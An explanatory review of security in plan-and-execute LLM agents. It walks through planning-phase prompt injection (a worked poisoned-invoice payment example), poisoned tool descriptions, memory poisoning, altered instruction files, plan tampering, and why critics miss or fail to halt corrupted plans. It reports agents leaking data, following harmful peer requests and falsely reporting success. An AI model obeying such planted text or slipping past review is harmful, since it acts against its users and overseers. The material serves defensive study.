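# Attack surfaces and accountability in plan-and-execute LLM agents

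## How plan-and-execute agents work and what each part trusts

A large language model (LLM) is a program that reads text and writes a continuation. An LLM agent lets such a model act by giving it tools, which are functions that search a mailbox, fill in a spreadsheet, run code or send a message. In a plan-and-execute agent, a planner turns the user's goal and the available context into an ordered list of steps, and executors then carry them out, usually by calling tools. Some authors call this design "plan-then-execute". In larger systems, the executors are specialised agents, or sub-agents. An orchestrator (often the planner itself) assigns steps to them and collects their results, and another model, the critic, reviews the plan or the results and gives a verdict.

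These components pass text to one another and often act on it without checking it, which gives an attacker several places to interfere. Failure attribution, the work of identifying the agent and step responsible for a failure, has to go back through the same handovers.

### One task from goal to result

Suppose that an accounts clerk asks an agent to pay the supplier invoices due this week. The system has a planner that also acts as orchestrator, a search agent with access to the company's document store, a spreadsheet agent, an email agent and a critic. The planner writes five steps:

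1. The search agent finds the invoices due this week.
2. The spreadsheet agent copies the supplier, amount and account number from each invoice into a payment sheet.
3. The spreadsheet agent compares the sheet with the purchase orders and the supplier register, and marks anything that does not match.
4. The email agent sends the sheet to the company's payments desk, which pays what the sheet lists.
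5. The email agent tells each supplier that the money is on its way.

Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, describe a step as a triple of an action, its inputs and its outputs. A plan is then a sequence of steps or, more generally, a directed graph of them. It can be a checklist in plain English, like the one above, or a small program in which the output of one step is a named input of the next. The checklist leaves more for the executor to interpret.

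Step 1 is only a sentence, so the search agent has to turn it into a tool call that specifies a folder and a date range. The tool then returns documents. In the architecture that Xiang and colleagues recommend, a policy enforcer stands between the agent and the tool and blocks any call that the task's policy does not allow. The search agent reports what it found, and the planner either moves on to step 2 or changes the plan. For example, if one invoice is an unreadable scan, the planner may add a step that asks the supplier for a new copy. Changing the plan in response to results is called replanning.

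Systems differ in when the review happens. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) puts an optional "verifier" between planning and execution, where it can stop a bad plan before anything irreversible happens. *PlanFlip* (Wang, 2026) models a critic that comes at the end and receives the goal, the plan and the executor's outputs. The critic returns one of three verdicts (aligned, drifted or unsafe) and a score for how far the run strayed.

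### Why builders separate planning from execution

The older approach chooses one action at a time. *ReAct* (2022) introduced the best-known version, in which the model writes a thought, which changes nothing in the outside world, takes an action such as a tool call, reads the resulting observation, and writes the next thought. A ReAct agent on the payment task would open the first invoice before deciding what to do about it. This lets the agent adapt quickly, but it also lets every document it opens change what it does next.

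An agent that writes its plan in advance is easier to predict and audit, because a person or program can read the plan before the run and compare it afterwards with what happened. Del Rosario and colleagues add that agents without a plan tend to take roundabout routes when steps depend on one another, and can get stuck repeating a failed call. Predictability is limited when the executor is a ReAct agent working on a single step, because the plan then fixes the order of the steps but not the tool calls within each one.

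The cost argument has better data. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had swarms of agents rebuild the SQLite database in the programming language Rust, using only SQLite's 835-page manual. Lin reports in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that all four combinations of models eventually passed the whole test suite, but at very different costs. GPT-5.5 in both roles cost $10,565, while Opus 4.8 as planner with the cheaper Composer 2.5 as worker cost $1,339. The workers accounted for $9,373 of the first total and $411 of the second. However, a cheaper planner does not always make the whole run cheaper. Planning with Fable 5 cost slightly less than with Opus 4.8, but the workers used several times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write, and that providers charge for), and the whole run cost substantially more.

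These savings are relative to a swarm that uses an expensive model throughout. A team of agents is still expensive compared with simpler uses of a model. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* reports that such a team uses about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while a single agent uses about four times as many.

The extra tokens allow agents to specialise. In Cursor's system, a planner never implements and a worker never plans, so neither fills its limited working context with the other's details. Anthropic's research system, with Claude Opus 4 in the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents, outperformed a lone Opus 4 by 90.2% on the company's internal research evaluation. Some of that gain may come from using more tokens, because Anthropic also found that token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance on a web-browsing benchmark. Separate evidence supports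 using the stronger model as the planner. *PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for planner-executor systems, found that a weak planner lowers performance on ordinary tasks more than a weak executor does.

Several current products work this way:

- Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a setting that plans with the company's Opus model and switches to Sonnet for execution, according to Anthropic's *Model configuration*.
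- In Anthropic's Research feature a lead agent saves its plan to a memory store, because the system truncates any context over 200,000 tokens. It then delegates to sub-agents and decides from their findings whether to create more of them.
- Microsoft's *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) describes a pattern called Magentic, in which a manager agent writes the plan, assigns specialists, checks progress after each round and replans when the team stalls. Developers can add a human review of the plan.

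### The plan as a function of goal and context

Wang writes the planner as a function:

plan = P(g, x)

Here g is the user's goal and x is the context, which is everything else the planner reads before it writes the plan: retrieved documents, tool results, and notes from earlier sessions. An attacker who cannot change g may still be able to add text ε to x. The planner then computes P(g, x ⊕ ε), where ⊕ means "with the following appended", and the attacker succeeds to the extent that this plan differs from P(g, x) in the way the attacker wants. The attacker doesn't need access to the model's internals or the user's account, because planting text in a web page or document that the planner will read is enough. The attack is a planning-phase injection when the planted text reaches the planner before it writes the plan.

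*What Guides the Agent?* (2026) uses a formula of the same form for a single tool call, y = F(q, C), where q is a trusted user query and C is context from untrustworthy third parties. It describes the agent as "honest but vulnerable", meaning that the agent does not itself aim to work against the user but may mistake planted text for guidance.

How much of x an outsider can write depends on the system. Under the definition Dongol (2026) adopts in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, an outsider can write none of it, because the planner fixes the plan from the user's request before the agent reads any untrusted content. Dongol treats the request, the planner and a runtime monitor through which every tool call passes as trusted. The content the agent reads is untrusted, and so is the model that reads it, because that model may obey anything in the content. Dongol proves security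 results under these assumptions, but they do not cover multi-agent systems or whether the planner wrote a correct plan.

Working systems are often looser. According to Anthropic's documentation, when Claude Code plans a change to a program, a read-only sub-agent can first explore the codebase. The planner needs this because it cannot plan a change to code it knows nothing about. But a codebase usually contains text the user did not write, and whatever the sub-agent reports about the codebase becomes part of x.

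Replanning adds more text to the planner's context, x. After k steps the planner computes P(g, x ⊕ r₁ ⊕ … ⊕ rₖ), where each r is the result of a step, so a planner that started with a clean context may read outside text the second time it runs. A system that never replans avoids this and keeps control-flow integrity, the property that untrusted data cannot change which actions run or in what order. Xiang and colleagues still consider replanning necessary for complex tasks, because even a missing software package can break a fixed plan. They say the central research problem is distinguishing harmless plan changes from malicious ones.

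### Why a model cannot reliably tell data from instructions

Text in x is dangerous because a model may follow instructions in it. Prompt injection means planting instructions in text that a model reads, so that the model follows someone other than its user. It is indirect when the instructions arrive through documents, web pages or tool results. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides an instruction in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model follows it.

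*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes the mechanism of prompt injection as F(p‖d): the software joins the developer's prompt p and the outside data d into one string, which the model F takes as input. Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which text from a web form ran as a database command. Parameterised queries solved it by fixing the command's structure before the user's text goes in, so the database engine can never treat that text as a command. David C warns against expecting the same solution for language models, since they only predict the next token and make no inherent distinction between data and instructions. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that natural language also has no grammar that separates the two, and concludes that the separation has to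 come from outside the model.

Developers tag each passage in the prompt as coming from the system, the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning, and train the model to give some of these sources more authority than others. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tests whether the model's internal representations follow these tags. The researchers trained classifiers on a model's internal activations, using passages that were identical except for their tags, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. They then gave one model, gpt-oss-20b, text that sounded like its own reasoning but was tagged as the user's. On average, the classifiers assigned an 85% probability that the model represented this text as its own reasoning and a 2% probability that it represented it as the user's, so the way the text sounded outweighed its tag.

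This measure also correlated with attack success. Over 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% at the lowest measured confusion to 70% at the highest.

Models do not obey every planted instruction. Another experiment by Ye and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the agent uploaded a secret file to a remote server. Plain injections succeeded 0–2% of the time on all but one model. The rates rose to 56–70% when the attacker added forged reasoning in the model's own style. A low success rate for known attacks is therefore weak evidence that a new attack will fail. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in the same space without enforcing a separation between them. The proof rules out a guarantee from the model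 alone, but it does not establish how rare successful attacks can become or what the surrounding software can enforce.

### What each handover takes on trust

Text passes between parts of the system at four kinds of handover, and at each one the receiving part usually cannot check some of what it accepts.

| Handover | What passes | What the receiver takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Context to planner | Documents, tool results, notes from earlier sessions | The text is true, and nothing in it is an order |
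| Plan to executor | One step, or the whole plan | The step serves the user's goal, and nobody has altered it since the planner wrote it |
| Agent to agent | A request or a partial result | The sender is the agent it appears to be, and acts for the same user |
| Result back to planner | Outputs, tool responses, an account of what happened | The step ran as reported, and the output contains only data |

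Dong and colleagues attacked three of the four by adding text to the planner's first input, the planner's message to the executor, and the executor's reply. Their attacker writes directly into these messages, which requires far more access than putting a document where an agent will find it.

The executor is poorly placed to notice a bad step, because in Wang's notation it is a function of the plan alone and has no access to the goal g to compare the step with. Only the critic receives both the goal and the plan, and it has to accept the reported outputs without checking them. The critic may also share the planner's weaknesses. Wang writes that most production pipelines run planner, executor and critic on the same backbone, the underlying language model, because this is cheap and simple. Cursor's bills suggest that it now costs less to use different models for planners and workers, but they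 give no similar reason to change the critic's model.

Requests between agents get little scrutiny. In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), every model tested carried out a harmful command when a peer agent asked for it, with no prompt injection involved. The experiment starts with a peer that already makes harmful requests, so it does not measure how hard it is to get a peer to make them. When the agents have different owners, the receiving agent also has to establish who is asking. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, covers this problem under inter-agent trust.

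In the payment task, the attacker can send the company an invoice but has no other access to its systems. The invoice looks ordinary and is saved in the document store with the rest, but it contains an instruction telling any model that reads it to have the money paid into an account the attacker controls. The supplier register still holds the correct account number, and the clerk's request is unaltered. If the planner looks through the document store before it writes the plan, the instruction enters at the first handover and can affect all five steps, including the check against the register in step 3. If the planner works from the clerk's request alone, the search agent reads the instruction first, in step 1, and can pass it on in its results to the planner and the spreadsheet agent.

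## How a plan is corrupted before it is carried out

An attacker can corrupt a plan through a planted document, such as the invoice in the payment task, or through other text the planner reads. This includes descriptions of the tools and agents it can use, notes from earlier sessions, and standing instructions from its developer or user. In these attacks, called planning-phase injections, the planner itself writes the bad plan. In plan tampering, the attacker changes the plan after the planner has finished it, which requires write access to where the system stores the plan or to the channel that carries it.

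Comparing a plan with a protected copy of the planner's output exposes later tampering. This check cannot detect an injection that corrupted the output itself, because there is no good copy to compare with.

Ordered roughly by the access they demand, the routes are:

| Route | What the attacker needs | How long the effect can last |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and tool results | To send or publish something the planner will read | Usually one task |
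| Tool and agent descriptions | To publish a tool or agent that the victim installs, or take over the source of one already in use | Every task until someone removes it |
| Stored memory | The same access as for documents, if the agent saves what it reads; otherwise write access to the memory store | Every later session that retrieves the entry |
| Standing instructions | An installed add-on that can write to the instruction files, or the user's own access | Every session until someone notices |
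| The written plan | Write access to the plan while the task runs | One task |

### What planted documents change

*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) describes a hypothetical help-desk agent that has to find out why a user called Bob cannot log in. An attacker only has to add one entry to the support logs, from an outside address, claiming that Bob is a verified administrator who needs higher privileges to test the login. When the agent reads the entry, it believes the claim and changes its plan from investigating the failure to giving Bob administrator rights. It grants the rights and records them in its memory, so it trusts Bob's requests more in a later session.

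Wang sorts the possible changes into four kinds. In the payment task they would look like this:

- The goal changes. The planted text claims to record what the clerk really meant, and the planner writes a plan for that instead, such as paying one supplier and leaving the rest.
- The order of steps changes. A supposed company rule puts a new step first, or moves the payment ahead of the check against the supplier register.
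- The assumed facts change. A false notice reports that a supplier has switched banks. The plan still looks like an ordinary payment run, but the money goes to the attacker's account.
- The agent's role changes. A supposed configuration update turns the planner into an urgent-payments agent with permission to skip checks.

Wang disguises all four as ordinary tool results or retrieved documents. None contains an explicit command to ignore earlier instructions, so a filter that looks for such phrases won't catch them. False facts are especially hard to spot in the finished plan because each step still looks reasonable on its own.

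### The share of steps changed

To express how far an attack spreads, Wang compares the attacked plan with the plan the same planner would have written without the attack. If each has n steps, the share of steps changed is

κ = (number of positions where the two plans differ) / n

If a tool used in step 5 of the five-step payment plan returns a false email address for one supplier, only that step goes wrong, so κ is at most 1/5, or 0.2. An injection that reaches the planner before it writes the plan can change all five steps. The plan might then search for different invoices, fill the sheet with account numbers from the attacker's note, skip the register check, send the email to another desk, and leave out the message to suppliers. In that case κ is 5/5, or 1.

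This contrast holds only if the corrupted result stays local, but later steps usually use the results of earlier ones. If step 1 returns an invoice with a false account number, step 2 copies the number into the sheet and step 4 sends it for payment. The written plan has not changed, so κ is 0, yet the damage has spread through the run. Step 3 can still stop it by comparing the sheet with the supplier register, but a corrupted plan can leave that check out.

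Replanning narrows the contrast further. If the planner revises the remaining steps after reading the tool result from step 1, that result can change four of the five steps.

The measure also has problems. It gives every step equal weight, so a plan that differs only in where step 2 finds the account numbers scores 0.2, though it may still lose all the money. In his experiments, Wang replaces the count of differing positions with an edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one plan into the other, divided by the length of the longer plan. He treats the two as the same quantity, but they can differ widely. If an attacker adds one step at the front of the payment plan and leaves the other five alone, every position differs and κ is 1, while the edit distance is one insertion in six steps, or about 0.17.

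Planners rarely write the same plan twice. In Wang's tests with GPT-4o, plans shifted by 0.14 to 0.40 without an attack, depending on the scenario, and by 0.26 to 0.95 under attack. A shift of 0.3 could therefore be ordinary variation.

### Is the planner a better target than the executor?

PEAR, a benchmark published by Dong and colleagues in October 2025, gives a direct comparison. It covers four simulated settings (banking, Slack messaging, travel and office work) with 84 ordinary user tasks and 120 attack tasks. One third of the attack tasks are meant to cause a harmful action, such as a recurring payment to the attacker, one third to leak private data, and one third to exhaust computing resources. For the injection tests, Dong and colleagues paired every user task with the harmful-action and privacy attacks for its setting, and ran each of the 1,680 combinations three times. An attack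 counted as successful if a program found that the harmful action had happened or the private data had leaked.

For harmful actions, the success rates were:

| Where the attacker adds text | GPT-5-mini as planner, GPT-5-nano as executor | Gemini 2.5 Flash in both roles |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's input | 82% | 89% |
| Executor's input | 61% | 85% |
| Executor's reply | 76% | 78% |

Attacks on the planner's input were the most effective in both systems. Dong and colleagues explain this by the planner's control over how the task is split up. With the GPT models there may be a simpler pattern, since the two higher rates were both for text that the planner reads, its input and the executor's reply. Gemini doesn't fit this pattern, because attacks on the executor's reply were the least effective there.

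Some of the gaps are small. For Gemini, the difference between the planner's input and the executor's input is only about three percentage points, although Wang's argument about shares of steps would suggest a large advantage for whoever reaches the planner. A likely reason is that most of these attacks need only one harmful action. An attacker who wants a single payment gains little by controlling the other four steps, unless one of them is a check.

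Because PEAR's attacker already has access to the system's internal messages, these rates don't measure how often an outsider could get text into those messages. The attack wording also differed between model families, so comparisons within a column are more reliable than comparisons across the table. For harmful actions, the GPT version was written as an extra requirement from the user, and the Gemini version as an urgent order that replaced the task.

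Dong and colleagues also conclude that, within a model family, configurations that do better on ordinary tasks are easier to attack. The evidence is thin, with only three configurations from each of two families. The attacks in this part of the study were also direct requests from the user, not injections, and refusing a harmful request is a different problem from ignoring planted text.

PEAR doesn't establish that more useful configurations are more vulnerable, though the claim may be right. The three GPT configurations completed 69.4%, 71.8% and 72.3% of ordinary tasks, with reported errors of 1.8 to 4.4 points, so their order is uncertain. Harmful requests succeeded 81.0%, 85.0% and 82.5% of the time, respectively, so the most useful configuration was not the most vulnerable. One Gemini configuration was highest on both ordinary tasks and harmful requests, but the other two were practically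 tied on ordinary tasks and still differed by 3.5 points on harmful requests. The privacy attacks do follow the claimed order in both families, though again with overlapping errors.

### Descriptions of tools and agents

A planner needs a description of each tool to assign work to it, so the system puts these descriptions in the planner's context. Many agents get them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to models. *When the Manual Lies* (2026), a benchmark for poisoned descriptions, assumes an attacker who can publish a tool to an MCP registry or compromise an open-source repository but has no access to the model.

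Such an attack can be hard to notice. In one test from *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026), a user asked an agent for everyone with access to door C. Before planning, the agent read a file whose description contained a planted instruction. The agent then wrote a database query that excluded door C, returned the people listed for other doors, and reported success. The query was valid, so there were no grounds for any safeguard at the execution stage to block it.

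*MCP-ITP* (2026) reports that earlier injection methods lose most of their effect when attackers put the text in a tool's description instead of its results.

In *Misleading the Planner through Deceptive Resumes*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions specifically for planners. They tested a system with a planner and seven worker agents on GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step tasks that involve web pages, documents, images and other files. They added text to the description of one worker, a database agent that stood in for a third-party product, and left its code, the other descriptions and the user's request unchanged.

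When the added text cast doubt on the web-search agent, the planner almost stopped using that agent, whose participation rate fell from 60% to 4%. The share of tasks solved fell from 84.31% to 37.25%. (These percentages fit a test set of 51 tasks, which would mean a drop from 43 solved tasks to 19.) Text that praised small steps raised the average plan from 2.0 subtasks to 6.3, more than doubled the running time and reduced success to 68.63%. Text that called for repeated checking more than doubled the number of tokens used, and success fell to 56.86%.

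The database agent did not have to run for this to happen, and it appears in none of the attacked plans in the example that Yu and colleagues print in full. Restricting what the database agent may do would not have helped, since the harm came from uncompromised worker agents following a bad plan.

Yu and colleagues classify attacks by the part of the plan they affect: the steps and their dependencies, the agent assigned to each step, or the step's instructions. Their results also show that a plan can have the right goal, a sensible order and correct facts, and still fail because the wrong agent has the work. Wang's four kinds of change leave this out. However, Yu and colleagues' attacks only make the system worse at its job or more expensive to run, and do not make it pursue the attacker's goal.

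The effect was in the same direction for all six planner models tested. It also appeared in a second multi-agent system, OWL, where biasing the planner against the web-search agent cut the success rate from 68.6% to 46.0%.

A manipulative description would not stand out in a marketplace. Yu and colleagues had a model classify 32,000 published agent descriptions from three marketplaces. In each marketplace, at least 23% contained something other than what the agent does, what input it needs, what it returns and the conditions for using it. Their proposed filter, DescGuard, rewrites each description at registration to keep only those four kinds of information. With the filter on, task success under the attack against the web-search agent returned to 84.31%. With clean descriptions, the filter lowered task success slightly, to 82.35%, a drop that would be one task out of 51. Yu and colleagues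 acknowledge that an attacker could study the filter and write a description that evades it.

### Stored memory

Agents that keep notes between sessions usually read some of them before starting the next task. Until recently, the evidence for attacks through these notes was weaker than it looked. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) argues that earlier attacks assumed access to the memory store or to the agent itself. One attack that worked through tool results needed the agent to store the same text hundreds of times.

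Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (November 2026) found in *MemoryDojo* that one exposure to planted text can be enough to corrupt a plan. They gave an agent a series of ordinary tasks, each in a new session, added the text to one tool result in the first session, and did not interfere again. After each session the memory system saved notes as usual, and before the next one it placed the notes it selected as relevant in front of the user's request. The main test used GPT-5.6-Luna, five open-source memory systems and 93 series of 3 to 35 sessions.

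Yang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent carried out the attacker's objective in at least one later session. Attacks succeeded in 14.5% to 45.7% of the series, depending on the memory system. After another model refined the planted text in practice runs, the range rose to 30.1% to 71.0%.

Most of the variation came after storage. With the unrefined text, four of the five systems saved some form of it in nearly every run, but the share of later sessions that retrieved it ranged from 33% to 90%. Graphiti, which keeps full records of past sessions but returns only short facts extracted from them, had the lowest share. Even after retrieval, the agent carried out the attacker's objective at most about a quarter of the time.

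Deleting one entry may not be enough to remove planted text, because an agent that acts on the text may save it again in the new session's record. In 18% to 40% of the sessions that retrieved the unrefined text, at least some of it came from entries written or changed after the original exposure.

A long harmless history offers some protection. In a test that mixed tasks from all four settings, Yang and colleagues filled the memory with about 50 earlier conversations before the attack. No attacks then succeeded against one system, Letta, but another, Memora, was still affected in 45% of the series. They measured the agent's actions and final responses, not written plans. But the agent receives the notes before it starts reasoning about the task, which is also when a planner would read them.

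Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, report that agents that save and retrieve more readily are easier to exploit, and that existing defences against prompt injection do not cover memory poisoning. A poisoned note need not contain an instruction, in which case a detector that searches for commands would miss it. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) includes attacks in which a tool result silently replaces a saved fact and a later request relies on the replacement. In the payment task, the attacker could change a supplier's account number in the agent's memory and wait for the clerk to ask for a payment to "the usual account".

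### Standing instructions

Many agents start a session by loading files of standing instructions, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. These instructions normally come from the user, so a planner has good reason to follow them. But *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that a skill, an installable package of instructions and scripts, can also write to these files. The agent cannot tell the skill's entries from the user's, and the entries remain after the user removes the skill. Test cases in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) apply the same attack to an agent's memory file. A skill adds a section without involving the agent, and the next time the agent starts, it treats the section as something it wrote itself.

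Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, tested attacks on OpenClaw, a personal agent with full access to its owner's computer. They connected it to live Gmail and Stripe accounts and tried to cause 12 harmful outcomes, such as an unauthorised refund. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent went ahead without asking for confirmation. Averaged over four models, attacks succeeded in 24.6% of runs with clean files. The rate was 64.3% after they changed the files that define the agent's identity and rules, 74.4% after they changed its memory, and 68.3% after they installed a malicious skill.

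The test program sent its prompts over Telegram, a channel that owners use to talk to the agent, and some of those prompts made the agent change its own files. The study is therefore much stronger evidence of what altered files can do than of how easily a stranger could alter them. The results also give reason to doubt that more capable models are always more vulnerable. Claude Opus 4.6, described in the study as the most capable of the four models, was the least affected, although its rate still rose from 10.0% to between 33.1% and 55.4%.

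Locking the files also blocks most legitimate changes. When the researchers told the agents to wait for the owner's approval before changing the files, the success rate of malicious changes fell from 87% to 5%. The rate for legitimate changes fell from 100% to between 0.5% and 13.2%, depending on the model. The agents had become more cautious about all changes instead of identifying the malicious ones.

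PEAR includes attacks on the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to a model. When the goal was a harmful action, changing the planner's system prompt worked 84% of the time with the GPT models and 85% with Gemini. Adding text to the planner's input worked at similar rates, 82% and 89%. The two attacks were worded differently, so small differences between the rates mean little. Still, access to the system prompt seems to have helped the attacker more by making the attack persist than by raising its chance of success.

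### Changing the written plan

Plan tampering changes a plan after the planner has written it. In *Context manipulation attacks*, Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025) tested this by inserting steps into the stored plan of Agent-E, a web agent with a planner and a separate agent that operates the browser. After each step, Agent-E's planner compares progress with the stored plan and adjusts the plan if necessary. The researchers call the attack "plan injection", but it is tampering, because the attacker needs write access to the agent's stored context. They consider such access realistic when an agent keeps its context in unprotected files on the user's device or with an outside cloud service, or when a browser extension is compromised.

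Inserted steps unrelated to the user's task, such as sending the user's address to an outside site during a recipe search, mostly failed. In the tests on private data, they succeeded 0% of the time because the planner checked them against the user's request and rejected them.

Steps on the same topic as the task succeeded more often, at 35.6%. The most successful version, which worked 53.3% of the time, added an intermediate step that made the private data seem relevant to the task. The planner was evidently checking whether a step fitted the task, but it had no reliable way to check whether the user had authorised it.

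The type of task made an even larger difference. When the attacker wanted a false answer to a factual question, inserted steps on the right topic succeeded 18.7% of the time and unrelated ones never did. For opinion questions, steps on the right topic succeeded 94.7% of the time and unrelated ones 70.7%. A web search can be used to disprove a false claim about which country has the most people, but not a claim about which gadget was the most influential. For advertisements, steps on the right topic succeeded 78.7% of the time.

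A second experiment used 45 web tasks in which the attacker tried to send personal data to an outside site. Without defences, changes to stored context and ordinary prompt injection each succeeded more than 80% of the time. Patlan and colleagues then marked all retrieved content as data and added safety rules to the system prompt. Prompt injection became much less effective, but a single insertion into Agent-E's plan, with the intermediate step, still worked in 46% of cases. This is not very surprising, since the markers covered web content, not the plan. The attacker also needed read access as well as write access, because a language model wrote each insertion after seeing what the agent had done so far.

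The same kind of insertion succeeded 63% of the time against the memory of Browser-use, an agent that chooses one action at a time without a separate planner. When the inserted steps only matched the topic, the rates were 20.6% for Agent-E and 31% for Browser-use. A planner that rereads its plan therefore gives some protection, at least with GPT-4o, the model behind both agents. Patlan and colleagues suggest that models with stronger reasoning may resist better, but they did not test this systematically.

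## Why reviewers pass a corrupted plan, and what makes a review binding

Agent-E's planner accepted many inserted steps that looked relevant to the user's request. Any reviewer can similarly read a corrupted plan and see nothing wrong. A review can also fail when the reviewer finds the problem but nothing in the system stops the run. In the payment task, the critic might approve a plan that skips the check against the supplier register, or it might object and the email agent might send the payment sheet anyway.

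These failures need different repairs. One is to make the critic better at detecting corrupted plans, and the other is to make the system act on the critic's objections. A system with only one of these repairs can still carry out the attacker's plan.

### Does the critic share the planner's blind spot?

In *PlanFlip* (July 2026), Wang argues that a critic using the same model as the planner will tend to miss the planner's mistakes. In his view, text that misleads the planner exploits a weakness the critic shares, so a second copy of the model adds no protection. He tested nine models in 3,479 runs, using one model as planner, executor and critic in each run. The tasks were a financial report, a medical question, a coding job and a travel plan, all with simulated tools.

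The results for GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B seem to fit the argument. For every kind of attack, their critics judged at least 95% of attacked runs aligned with the goal, although the plans had shifted well beyond their usual variation. A changed plan can still serve the user, so Wang had two models score 200 of these runs from 0 to 1 on how well the plan fitted the goal. Clean plans scored 1.0, while attacked plans that the critic had approved averaged 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.68 for Llama. This is fair evidence that the critics missed real damage.

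The evidence that the shared backbone caused the misses is much weaker. Wang describes both judges as independent of the attacked systems, but one of them, Llama-3.3-70B, was scoring plans from a Llama pipeline. It marked those plans down, in close agreement with the other judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, which should not have happened if Llama were unable to detect faults in its own plans. When Wang prompted Llama to critique its own plans, it caught between 30% and 100% of the attacks, depending on the kind. (The paper's text gives this figure as zero, but its own table contradicts that.) GPT-4o caught at most 10% of attacks on itself, so it remains the better example of a model that misses faults in its own plans.

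The critics may also have approved for other reasons. Their prompt differed from the judges', and they also read the executor's outputs, which may have looked reassuring. In Wang's notation, the critic does not receive the planner's context, so planted text can influence it only through the plan and the outputs.

Every critic in Wang's main test shared its planner's backbone. The GPT-5 and Qwen-Plus critics still flagged more than half of the attacked runs, so a shared backbone is evidently not enough to make a critic miss most attacks. It may still make misses more likely. Testing different critic backbones with the same planner would settle the question, but Wang did not run that experiment.

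### What "attack success" counts

Wang counts an attack as successful when the critic returns "drifted" or "unsafe", so a critic that approves every corrupted plan produces a success rate of zero. Most security studies would treat that approval as the worst possible result. Wang's claim that capability makes planners more vulnerable relies on this measure, on which GPT-5 had the highest attack success rate, 0.68.

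The size of the change in the plan, measured by edit distance, does not depend on the critic. Averaging Wang's results over the four tasks gives:

| Model in all three roles | Attacked runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Plan shift without attack | Plan shift under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68% | 18% | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 2% | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 0% | 0.20 | 0.73 |
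| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

GPT-5's plans were about as far from their clean versions as GPT-4o's, and they started from a higher level of ordinary variation. Llama's plans moved furthest, yet its attack success rate was zero. GPT-5 stands out because its critic objected. The critic also objected to 52% of clean travel plans, so some of the 0.68 reflects its readiness to object. These results are compatible with GPT-5 having one of the better critics in the test, and they don't show that it is a weak planner.

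The definition of a successful attack also changes partway through the paper. Wang reports a success rate of 1.00 for runs without a critic because the plan went ahead unopposed, but he counts an unopposed plan as a failed attack when there is a critic. He is therefore comparing two different quantities when he concludes that adding a critic reduces success from 1.00 to between 0.04 and 0.69.

### Comparing the plan with a reference

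Wang proposes two further checks. In the goal check, the planner's own backbone model scores how closely each step matches the user's goal, and the check raises an alarm if the average score is below 0.4. In the reference-planner check, a model from another family writes its own plan for the same goal without seeing the planted text. A program then measures the edit distance between the two plans and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds 0.4.

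The reference planner flagged 43% to 89% of attacked GPT-4o runs, depending on the kind of attack, and 80% to 100% of attacked Llama runs. The goal check flagged 12% to 75% of the GPT-4o runs and 2% to 23% of the Llama runs. Wang concludes that security requires using different backbones.

However, the reference planner also flagged every attacked DeepSeek-R1 run, even though Wang reports that the attacks left those plans unchanged. He counts these flags as detections. If the plans were unchanged, the flags were false alarms, probably because two models had planned the same task differently.

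Wang gives no false-alarm rate for this check on clean plans, and there is reason to expect a high one. Clean plans by the same model for the same task differed by up to 0.54 on average (for OpenAI's o1 on the financial report), above the alarm threshold. Plans from different models would probably differ more. The reported detection rates can't show that the check is useful, because a check that flagged every plan would also detect every corrupted one.

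The zeros for DeepSeek-R1 are odd. Wang ran the planners at a setting that allows some randomness, and every other model's clean plans varied on at least some tasks, but DeepSeek-R1's never did. His program may have failed to read DeepSeek-R1's plans and treated them as empty. Two empty plans would be identical to each other and as far as possible from any reference plan. Wang credits the model's explicit reasoning with resisting the attacks, but o1 is also a reasoning model and its plans shifted substantially.

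### When a flag stops nothing

The same researcher's September 2026 paper, *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (Wang, 2026), examines what happens after a reviewer objects. It studies agents built like Reflexion, a design in which a model writes a plan, criticises it and revises it. The designers intended the criticism to improve the work, so the controller, the program that runs the loop, hands any objection back to the planner as advice and carries on. Wang calls the missing connection between the objection and a halt the "enforcement gap".

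He describes it with two probabilities. The probability that the reviewer flags a corrupted plan is p_d, and the probability that the controller then halts is p_e. He argues that

attack success rate ≥ 1 − p_d × p_e

With his value of 0.71 for p_d, the formula gives:

- If the controller ignores every flag (p_e = 0), at least 100% of attacks succeed.
- If it halts on half of them (p_e = 0.5), at least 64.5% succeed.
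- If it halts on all of them (p_e = 1), at least 29% succeed.

Under the formula, raising detection from 0.71 to 0.99 has no effect when p_e is 0 and lowers the minimum by 14 percentage points when p_e is 0.5.

But Wang's measurements don't fit the bound. When the controller ignored every flag, attacks succeeded in 48.3% of runs rather than nearly 100%. He attributes the difference to runs that stopped by themselves and says p_e was small but above zero. But the formula gives 48.3% only if p_e is about 0.73.

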